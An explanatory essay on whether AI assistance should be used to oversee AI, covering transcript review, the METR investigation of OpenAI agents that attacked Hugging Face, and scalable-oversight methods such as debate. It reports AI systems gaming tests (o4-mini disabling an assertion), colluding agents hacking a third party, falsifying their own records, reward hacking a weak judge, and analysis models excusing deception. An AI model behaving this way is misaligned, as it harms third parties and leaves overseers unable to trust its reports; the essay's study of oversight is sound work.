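# When oversight of AI systems should refuse AI assistance and when it cannot

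## What it means to use AI to oversee AI

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what it does, judging whether its behaviour is acceptable, and stepping in when it is not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and adds that it "may be technologically supported". Increasingly, that support comes from AI. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors use large language models, the systems that write text and computer code, to check what other language models have done. People disagree about how much of this checking to hand over to AI.

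The overseer is the person or team responsible for judging a system's behaviour, and the system under review is the one they judge. An assistant is an AI system that the overseer uses in making that judgement. In unaided review, people decide without first seeing any assistant's output.

### The work of oversight

Much of the work of overseeing AI is rating answers. A person marks a model's answer as true or false, or as helpful or harmful, and developers use these ratings to train or evaluate the model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave online workers a search engine and asked them to rate the factual accuracy of single sentences from Google's Gemini models.

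Other overseers run tests before a company releases a model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, describes two stages in the companies' own assessments. Staff first measure a model's capabilities, then assess whether its safeguards are adequate. Outside organisations can confirm or supplement either stage. SecureBio, for example, assesses unreleased models for biological risks. Some evaluators think testing just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a model with bad aims can already do harm during training or internal tests.

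When something goes wrong, overseers investigate. In the summer of 2026, the evaluator METR sent a small team to OpenAI to find out why the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Most of this work ends in a written assessment of how risky the system is, with the supporting evidence. The assessment does not stop anything by itself. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) notes that audits produce information that others then have to act on.

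An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, with little human input. It can run commands, edit files or search the web, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. A transcript records the agent's actions, their results and, where available, the agent's written reasoning. Transcripts matter because a final score doesn't show how the agent achieved it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent may fix a bug because it understood the problem or because it found the finished repair in the project's history, and the score is the same. Transcripts are also long. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 of them, and many transcripts from its tests held the equivalent of dozens of pages.

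### Did the coding agent cheat? Five grades of assistance

In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for agents that had cheated on tests. One test, SWE-bench Verified, gives an agent a real bug from a public software project and uses automatic checks to decide whether the agent has fixed it. In one task, an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition does not hold, failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini instead turned the assertion into a comment, which the computer ignores, and passed.

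CAISI counted this as cheating, but programmers sometimes delete an assertion for good reasons. To decide whether an edit is cheating, an overseer needs to know what the agent was supposed to do and how the edit changed the program. How much an AI assistant helps with this can vary widely.

The most limited use of AI in oversight is to search and sort transcripts. A keyword search could list every transcript in which an agent touched a line containing "assert", but keyword searches can miss relevant results. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for agents that had refused a task, using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed clear refusals in other wording. A language model can search by meaning instead. CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" AI reviewers, which flagged too much, and have people discard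 the false alarms.

At this grade a person still reads the transcripts that the search flags and makes the decision, but if the search leaves out o4-mini's transcript, nobody opens it. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise overseers to read a sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) validated its AI search by checking only the flagged transcripts, which measures false alarms but not misses.

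In the second grade, the assistant gathers evidence about one case and offers no opinion. It collects the number of the message in which o4-mini edited the assertion, the passage of the bug report about duplicates, and the repair that the project's own programmers made. CAISI had its AI reviewers return message numbers so that people could go straight to the relevant messages. The fact-checking tool that Jain and colleagues built had a comparable setting, in which raters saw search results and quotations but none of the AI's reasoning. This saves the overseer time, but the overseer depends on the assistant's selection of evidence.

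The third grade is criticism, in which the assistant argues one side. It might write that silencing the assertion leaves the overlapping entries in place, so the program carries on with bad data, and that the bug report asked for something else. A reviewer who doesn't know the code might never have noticed this alone. But the reviewer still has to work out what could be said for the other side, such as that the assertion was obsolete.

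At the fourth grade, the assistant gives a verdict on whether the agent cheated, possibly with a degree of confidence. A person may treat the verdict as advice, though experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that people then rely on it too heavily. The verdict may also be final. CAISI suggests that where rule-breaking is common, evaluators could build an AI judge into the scoring to mark offending attempts as failures automatically. Other arrangements divide the cases between the AI and people. Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. They let the AI's rating stand where confidence was above 0.62, and people rated the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences.

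Finally, the assistant can do the whole analysis. It decides what counts as cheating, writes the criteria, reads the transcripts, counts the cases and drafts the finding. The overseer receives a conclusion, such as that o4-mini cheated on 5 of 498 tasks, and can test it only by redoing part of the work. This already happens. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators write that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes agents at Anthropic that design tests for new models and run open-ended investigations of them, though with many limitations.

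An overseer rarely relies on AI to the same degree at every step. CAISI used AI to search, locate the evidence and score, and its staff then confirmed every case of successful cheating that it published. They did not read everything the AI had passed over, and they acknowledged that they may have missed some cheating.

### Two opposed claims

Some argue that overseers should work without AI because any check made with AI inherits its faults. Language models miss things, invent things and can favour the wrong side. Dubois and colleagues report that AI reviewers sometimes find content in a transcript that is clearly not there, and sometimes prefer their own outputs or those of similar models. A second AI checking the first would have the same weaknesses, and so would a third. Kirgis and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, writing that AI judges may bring back "many of the same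 problems one level up", with no obvious place to stop. People also make mistakes, but on this view their mistakes at least differ in kind from those of the system they are judging.

The other side holds that people alone cannot read enough or judge well enough, so refusing AI assistance means having no real oversight. The Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society at George Mason University argues that AI models are too complex, too fast and too deeply embedded in decisions for manual oversight to keep pace. Suppose that five of 498 transcripts contain cheating, as with o4-mini, and that a team has time to read 50 of them, chosen at random. The team will miss all five about 59 percent of the time. More time does not solve the separate problem of judgment. On the full set of Gemini sentences, Jain and colleagues' AI rater was more accurate than the human raters. An organisation that refuses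 assistance under these conditions can still report that humans are in charge, but Gaube and colleagues warn against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Both claims can be true, because one concerns the quality of an AI check and the other the lack of an alternative. Neither fully establishes its conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues answer the first by arguing that reading a fixed text for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent reader. That seems right for o4-mini's assertion, which is easy to see once someone looks. The argument is less reassuring where the assistant and the system under review go wrong for the same reason.

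Even when people cannot do a job themselves, an AI assistant may not do it well either. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. They concluded that the auditors were very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but did not seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. Whether AI assistance is good enough therefore depends on what the overseer needs to find out.

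### What an overseer can refuse

The disagreement sounds more absolute than it needs to, partly because an overseer can refuse AI for more or less of the work. An overseer can refuse it for a whole evaluation. For the cheating question, programmers would then have to read every transcript themselves, which is feasible for forty short transcripts but not for tens of thousands of long ones.

Overseers lose much less by refusing AI assistance for a single step. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people who label a sample of transcripts to measure an AI reviewer's accuracy should ideally not see that reviewer's output. Their careful judgements are reference labels, the standard against which the reviewer is measured, and they make a poorer standard if the labeller has already read the reviewer's verdict, such as "cheated". AI can do the rest of the evaluation without affecting these labels.

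An overseer can also accept AI assistance in general but refuse one kind of assistant. For example, an overseer checking o4-mini might rule out other OpenAI models, or any model for which there is no specific evidence that it will not mislead. Hall and Thompson list as an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

### Three things "independent" can mean

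People on both sides say that oversight should be independent, and they often mean different things.

Two checks have statistically independent errors if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of cheating and their errors are independent, only 1 percent escapes both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same cases, 10 percent escapes and the second reviewer adds nothing. CAISI combined the scores of several "independent" AI reviewers to smooth out occasional errors by one of them. This works to the extent that the errors are unrelated, which running the models separately does not guarantee. A shared error is a mistake that the assistant and the system under review both make, unintentionally, because they resemble each other.

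A checker has independent interests if it does not gain from a particular verdict. This can be hard to establish for people. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, because its checklist item on staff covers current work for the developer or a direct competitor but not a pending job offer. It cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which the answer on the form was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. With an AI assistant, the worry is collusion, meaning that the assistant knowingly misreports in favour of the system under review. Unlike a shared error, collusion requires something like a motive.

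The last sense is independence from the developer's money and access. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators disclose that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, though they stand by their findings. Bak-Coleman regards future access as leverage that AEF-1 cannot address. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would improve their access but might make them more dependent. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that this was a recipe for "cultural capture".

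An evaluator can be independent of a developer but rely on its models, or the reverse. A university team that uses an OpenAI model to read o4-mini's transcripts may have no financial ties to OpenAI, but the assistant may make the same errors as o4-mini. OpenAI employees who read the transcripts unaided avoid that risk, but the company pays them. Refusing AI assistance removes the assistant's errors and any motives it may have, but it doesn't change who pays the overseer or who controls the overseer's access.

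## When there is too much for people to read

Part of the case for AI assistance is the following argument about volume. The overseer's question can be answered only from the record of what the agents did. People don't have time to read the whole record, and reading part of it would not be enough. AI assistants can read all of it well enough for their findings to be useful. An overseer who refuses assistance has therefore given up on answering the question.

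Each of these steps can fail. Sometimes people have time to read the whole record, sometimes part of it is enough, and sometimes the assistant reads it too poorly to help. METR's investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, is a good test because the investigators described in detail how they worked and what went wrong.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on separate hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages and used it to help one another cheat. Roughly 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

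Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood made three two-day visits to OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, including what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, how much they worked together, and whether they hid what they were doing. Answering these questions required examining what the agents themselves had said and done.

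OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files. Ordinary software had already cut the material down. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a plain text search for the board's address found 1,196 transcripts, most of the final set. The board was part of a store of some 20 million entries. Because the agents began every message with the same two letters, another simple search cut these to 1.2 million, most of them fragments of files. Overseers need AI only if such tools are not enough, and here they were not enough. METR reports that most of the remaining transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word.

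The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to do the reading. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident were copies of Sol. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not use.

The investigators ran twelve "sweeps" through the whole set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. Sol went through each transcript in sections short enough to process at once, listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained them and rated each from 1 to 5. An analysis agent, also running on Sol, then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read write-ups and selected passages, and checked what they could. This work accounts for the roughly $400,000 of free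 model use that METR disclosed.

### Sixty thousand hours

The transcripts hold about as much text as 10,000 typical novels, according to an estimate by Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*. Assume that a novel has 90,000 words, that a person reads 250 words a minute, and that a working year has 2,000 hours, all of them spent reading. Then:

- 10,000 novels × 90,000 words = 900 million words
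- 900 million words ÷ 250 words a minute = 3.6 million minutes, or 60,000 hours
- 60,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = 30 working years for one reader

That makes about 46 hours for an average transcript. At eight hours a day for six days, the three investigators had 144 hours between them, enough for about three of the 1,300 transcripts.

The estimate is probably low, because it implies an average of just under a million tokens per transcript, and METR describes many as several times longer. If the average were three million, one reader would need almost a century. A practised reader would skim the program output that makes up a lot of a transcript, but even someone who could safely skip nine words in ten would need three years by the original estimate.

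The investigators could have read the messages instead. Not counting the files, they identified about 63,000 messages, which would take about 84 hours to read, assuming 20 words each. But the agents wrote in dense abbreviations, and METR found the messages hard to understand without the surrounding transcripts.

For the last visit, OpenAI raised the limit on the investigators' use of its models to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the models can process 900 million words once in about three minutes. METR says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The investigators are not neutral about their own method, but the arithmetic supports their claim.

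### What the analysis agents got wrong

Sol made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. An analysis agent working on an early figure missed a large amount of data. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed that account and suggested that it might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the attacker's actions. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers approved the robbery.

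Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that the agents' output was often overconfident or very hard to understand, and that a single analysis agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. To cover the whole record, many copies of Sol each read a piece, and another copy or a person then had to fit the pieces together.

The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to review much of the final output from three of the twelve sweeps. At an assumed 400 words a page, a thousand pages take about 27 hours to read, which three people can manage. Checking them takes far longer, because each claim has to be traced to a transcript, and a short excerpt is rarely clear on its own.

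METR states three limitations of this reliance on AI. The report may contain errors nobody has caught. The investigators' impressions may reflect Sol's biases, such as its tendency to judge the agents charitably. And the method would not have protected the investigators if Sol had deliberately misled them, though they saw no case of this.

METR also believes that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of Sol's errors. Albergotti concludes that countering AI with AI fell short in a real-world test. It did fall short of careful human reading of the whole record, but three people could not have done that reading in six days. Without Sol, they would have had a few transcripts, or a pile of messages they could barely interpret, and they could hardly have worked out from either that some 700 agents joined the attack.

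How much to trust a finding depends on whether a person can check it. When Sol reports that an agent did something, it can cite the passage, which an investigator can then read in context. But a person can confirm that no agent did something only by reading all the transcripts. One sweep for agents that tried to warn a human about the attack found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did, and the finding of "none" depends almost entirely on Sol. Counts have a similar weakness. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified parts of their own records, and this count is a minimum because the investigators know of several cases that the sweep missed.

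AI reading may also narrow what an investigation looks for. Sloan (2026) argues in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph* that a model that reads documents to answer questions gives you answers to those questions, while a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. The falsified records support this. An earlier sweep for deception missed them, and the investigators designed a sweep for them only on their last visit, after follow-up analysis had found some examples. The investigators also tried searching without a fixed question, by asking an agent to look through the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, although it found some real conflicts between agents. The investigators also read some randomly chosen stretches of transcript themselves, which takes little time and does not require anyone to guess what to look for.

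### Reading a sample

People could also do without AI by reading a random sample of the transcripts. Samples are good for measuring how common something is, and the investigators relied on one to estimate how much evidence they were missing. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for each one's author in the transcripts. This test, which OpenAI repeated on a larger scale, showed that the set held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied around 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. When the investigators ran the test again, the agent found the likely author for 99 out of 100 messages.

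A sample also works well when each transcript can be understood alone. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that researchers in the project behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard applied automated analysis to 2,184 of about 25,000 runs. In one run, a model came across the test's own dataset in a web search and found the answer there. That transcript alone is enough to prove that this happened. A random sample would show roughly how often it happens, though it might miss rare events.

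At OpenAI, the important events were spread across many transcripts. One agent would propose a project, and others would take up parts of it and pass some of that work on. Suppose someone reads a random sample of 30 of the 1,300 transcripts in full, which takes about 1,400 hours. The chance that the sample includes both sides of a given exchange between two agents is about 1 in 1,900 (30/1,300 × 29/1,299). For a chain of three agents, it is about 1 in 90,000. Even a sample of half the transcripts would include both sides of only about a quarter of the exchanges. When the sample includes only the receiving agent's transcript, the reader can see the messages it received but not why the other agent sent them.

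Gaps like these limited what the investigators could learn from their first 285 transcripts. After two visits, they knew that the agents had names and told one another to hold or go ahead. But Cotra says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that they could not tell whether these commands did anything or were "weird play-acting". They also thought PHASEONE was a stage in some large project, when it was a name, usually for one particular agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments. They learned this only on the last visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts and could follow messages from writer to reader. By then they had also done more work and could use Sol at a higher rate, so the additional transcripts may not be the only reason they learned more. But more work on the first 285 transcripts could not have supplied the missing ones.

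Instead of choosing transcripts at random, a person could read one, note which agents it mentions, and read those agents' transcripts next. This keeps the connections between transcripts, but it is slow. Cotra gives the example of a project on which 21 agents worked, and 21 average transcripts would take nearly 1,000 hours to read. The reader would then understand one project but have little idea how typical it was.

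### More time and more readers

METR's judgement that unaided work was infeasible applies to the time the investigators had, and an organisation can allow more time. Thirty people could read for 60,000 hours in a year. At an assumed $50 an hour, they would cost $3 million, compared with $400,000 for Sol. A large company or a government could afford this after a serious incident. If METR is right about human researchers, the team's report would also contain fewer errors.

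Adding staff helps less when the answer is needed quickly. An organisation would need 1,250 readers to finish in six eight-hour days, and each would read about one transcript. Like the analysis agents, each reader would know only a small part of what happened. If they wrote five pages per transcript, someone would then have to combine 6,500 pages.

An investigation that takes a year also finishes too late to help with some decisions about safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents turned to the company's own internal networks from July 13 to 19, and that the company was changing its safeguards partly because of a forthcoming model, Astra.

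But the deadline was partly a choice. OpenAI and the investigators had planned for only two days, which OpenAI extended twice. In early August the investigators proposed a broader set of data and offered to go ahead without it, as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the faster option, then supplied a somewhat narrower version of the data in mid-August. An organisation that gives overseers very little time can make AI assistance unavoidable, even where people could have done the reading with more time.

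AI saved time in Hugging Face's response to the attack but was not indispensable. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Saving that time is a strong reason to use AI during an attack, when the company needs to know which passwords and keys to replace, but a weaker reason in an investigation that can wait a week.

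Hugging Face also found that the assistant may not be available when it is needed. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI's investigators ran into similar filters until the company gave them access to a version of Sol without the filters. If overseers cannot do the reading themselves, a supplier can stop their work by leaving such filters on.

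### Giving people less to read

Developers could reduce the amount of material their agents produce. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the incident used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". It also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. If OpenAI had removed those tasks, or limited how long an agent could keep trying, the investigators would have had much less to read, and the attack might not have happened. Neither change would shorten a record that already exists, however, and a developer that limits its agents' effort in tests learns less about what they do without the limit.

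Stopping the agents sooner would also have shortened the record. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But that monitoring relies on AI to read the agents' reasoning, so it would have spared people some of the later reading by having AI read more earlier.

A shorter text isn't always easier to oversee, either. The agents abbreviated heavily, partly because messages on the board had a length limit, and the investigators admit they never worked out what some phrases meant. Greenblatt warns that future models may do most or all of their reasoning in internal numerical states, without words. People would then have less to read because much of the evidence would be missing. Overseers also can't control how much activity an outside attacker generates. Hugging Face's engineers, quoted in Willison (2026),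 write that AI agents sharply increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

Better records would save work without losing evidence. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators used analysis agents to help reconstruct the times from points in the transcripts where an agent happened to see the time. They then checked 20 of the reconstructed times against exact ones from OpenAI. Agents had chosen their own names on the message board, and the investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. If OpenAI's systems had logged the time of every action and the author of every message, ordinary software could have put the messages in order and matched them to the transcripts. The investigators would still have needed Sol for most of the reading, but not to work out who wrote each message and when.

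## When people cannot judge the work unaided

The investigators at OpenAI mainly lacked time, but there is other work that people cannot judge no matter how much time they have. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith imagines a giant team of ordinary online workers who have to evaluate a new piece of string theory research. Another year or another thousand workers would not help much, because nobody on the team can tell whether a derivation is sound.

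An AI assistant might supply some of the ability people lack. Researchers have proposed several ways of using one, under the name "scalable oversight". Most of these rest on the hope that people can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out, even if they could not have found it themselves.

### Criticism

In the simplest proposal, one model answers a question, a second model criticizes the answer, and a judge reads both and decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

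More recent evidence comes from scientific peer review. The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on AI, tried AI reviews alongside human ones. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6 percent of responding committee members agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21.3 percent disagreed. But 49.4 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One of them credited an AI with a major issue that no human reviewer had mentioned. These are the opinions of experts, who can usually tell whether an objection is good, but a judge who knows less than the critic may not be able to.

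Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case, using weaker AI models as the judges. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. In three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic than without it. In the other two, the critic made no difference. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

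The successful pairs differed from the unsuccessful ones in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did much less checking once it had a criticism to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. A good criticism of a program might give an input on which the program fails, and someone who could never have found that input can still run the program on it.

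### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question before a judge. In each round both write an argument, and each then sees the other's argument and can attack it. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, which would give the model defending the true answer an advantage. Training models to win debates would then favour honest arguments.

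Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence. The best recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Non-experts recruited online chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again.

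Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not that statement was true, the share did not change significantly (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). When the researchers combined several people's answers after a debate and gave more weight to confident answers, 65.3 percent of the group decisions were correct.

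Debate can correct false beliefs, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time after a debate, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. That error rate is far too high for deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

Weaker AI judges did not reliably benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that may be due to chance. Results for AI judges were more favourable in an earlier study of COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where models instructed to judge as particular kinds of people reached 78.5 percent with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges.

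It is also unclear whether debate beats asking a good model. An adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared other forms of help with a strong model that was free to give its own answer, and none did better overall. The paper also reports no known public test with human judges in which any such method did better. Carro and colleagues do not settle the question, because they also assigned their adviser a side.

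### Splitting the task

An overseer can also break a hard question into easier ones. People or models answer the parts, people check the answers they can judge, and someone combines the results. One early version had a model summarise a long book piece by piece, so a person could compare each summary with a short text. Another proposal, iterated amplification, combines answers to easy questions into an answer to a harder one and trains a model on the result. The improved model can then help with even harder questions.

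One could decide whether o4-mini cheated, for example, by asking what the bug report required, what the edit changed, and whether the program still did its job afterwards. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that not all tasks split cleanly, that parts can lose their context, and that it is an open question which tasks can usefully be split. For tasks that do not split, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the judgement by expertise, so that experts who cannot verify the whole answer alone can each contribute what they can judge from their own field.

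These methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol outside research.

### Safety research that looks right

All three methods assume that someone can eventually recognise a correct answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that this holds for the most important question an overseer faces. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe, and people use that research to decide whether to deploy it.

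The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, though people may still do it well. For example, people easily recognise a bus in a picture, but nobody can specify exactly what makes the picture show one. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Their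 historical example is the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Most physicists of the 19th century accepted it without good evidence. Asking more physicists would not have helped, because they shared the mistake.

A safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this kind. One is measuring a model's safety indirectly. Researchers cannot give an advanced model a real chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on these substitutes reveals about how the model would act if it could do serious harm.

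The other task is combining correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model is scheming. A harmless model passes all of the ten papers' tests, and a scheming one has a 50 percent chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming model would then pass every test. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 41. An assessment that treated the tests as independent would therefore understate the risk by a factor of about 100, even though each paper may be correct as far as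 it goes. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would leave that chance at about 1 in 41.

### Why the errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers face both tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI-produced research will be harder to find than errors in human research.

The best supported is what they call optimisation pressure. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured a similar process with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when the judge, a weaker model, accepted its solutions. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training. The Gemini model improved at first, but then the share of its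 solutions that were correct fell while the share the judge accepted kept rising.

Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, and accuracy held up as training went on. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. But the training rewarded the critic for winning, too. In early runs it learned to write at such length that the judge sided with it on almost every problem, and the researchers had to impose a 150-word limit. An overseer who relies on AI criticism is therefore relying on text that training may have made persuasive without making it correct.

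AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers do not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. This is easy to fix once someone points it out.

AI agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods may make more correlated errors than human researchers do. A later section discusses how to measure this. AI agents can also produce far more research than people can. With more evidence, there are more hidden connections within it, and reviewers have less time for each piece.

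Finally, making a very advanced AI safe may involve arguments that people cannot follow at all. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and it applies more to future systems than to present ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks, but the researchers could see it doing so.

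In most of science, undetected errors eventually come to light because later work fails. Here, that could be disastrous if people have already deployed a dangerous model by then. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate or task-splitting would solve the problem in their current form. Splitting an assessment produces questions that experts may also disagree about, such as how relevant one experiment is to the next model. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But someone has to combine the judgments, and existing methods have no good way of combining probabilities that depend on one another.

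Overseers need an AI assistant much more when they cannot judge a piece of work themselves, but they are then also much less able to tell when the assistant is wrong. When they can judge the work, the assistant saves them effort and they can catch its mistakes. The successful judges in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues had a critic that knew more than they did, and they could check its claims. An overseer who cannot judge the work may have such a critic but be unable to check what it claims.

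As a partial solution, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help on tasks that experts can grade. If the non-experts do well, that is some reason to trust the same help on a harder task, though it means extrapolating from work that somebody can grade to work that nobody can. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that people have a good record of judging research that they can test by experiment or check by formal methods, and that a lot of safety research is of this kind. AI could do a great deal of this research first, including work on better ways of evaluating the rest. He also notes that overseers do not have to start with superhuman research, because recognising AI work as good as that of the best human experts would already help a great deal.

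### A proof too long to read

In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure that a result is correct even though they could not have produced or followed it themselves. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, had been open since 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 70 years to read at ten pages a day.

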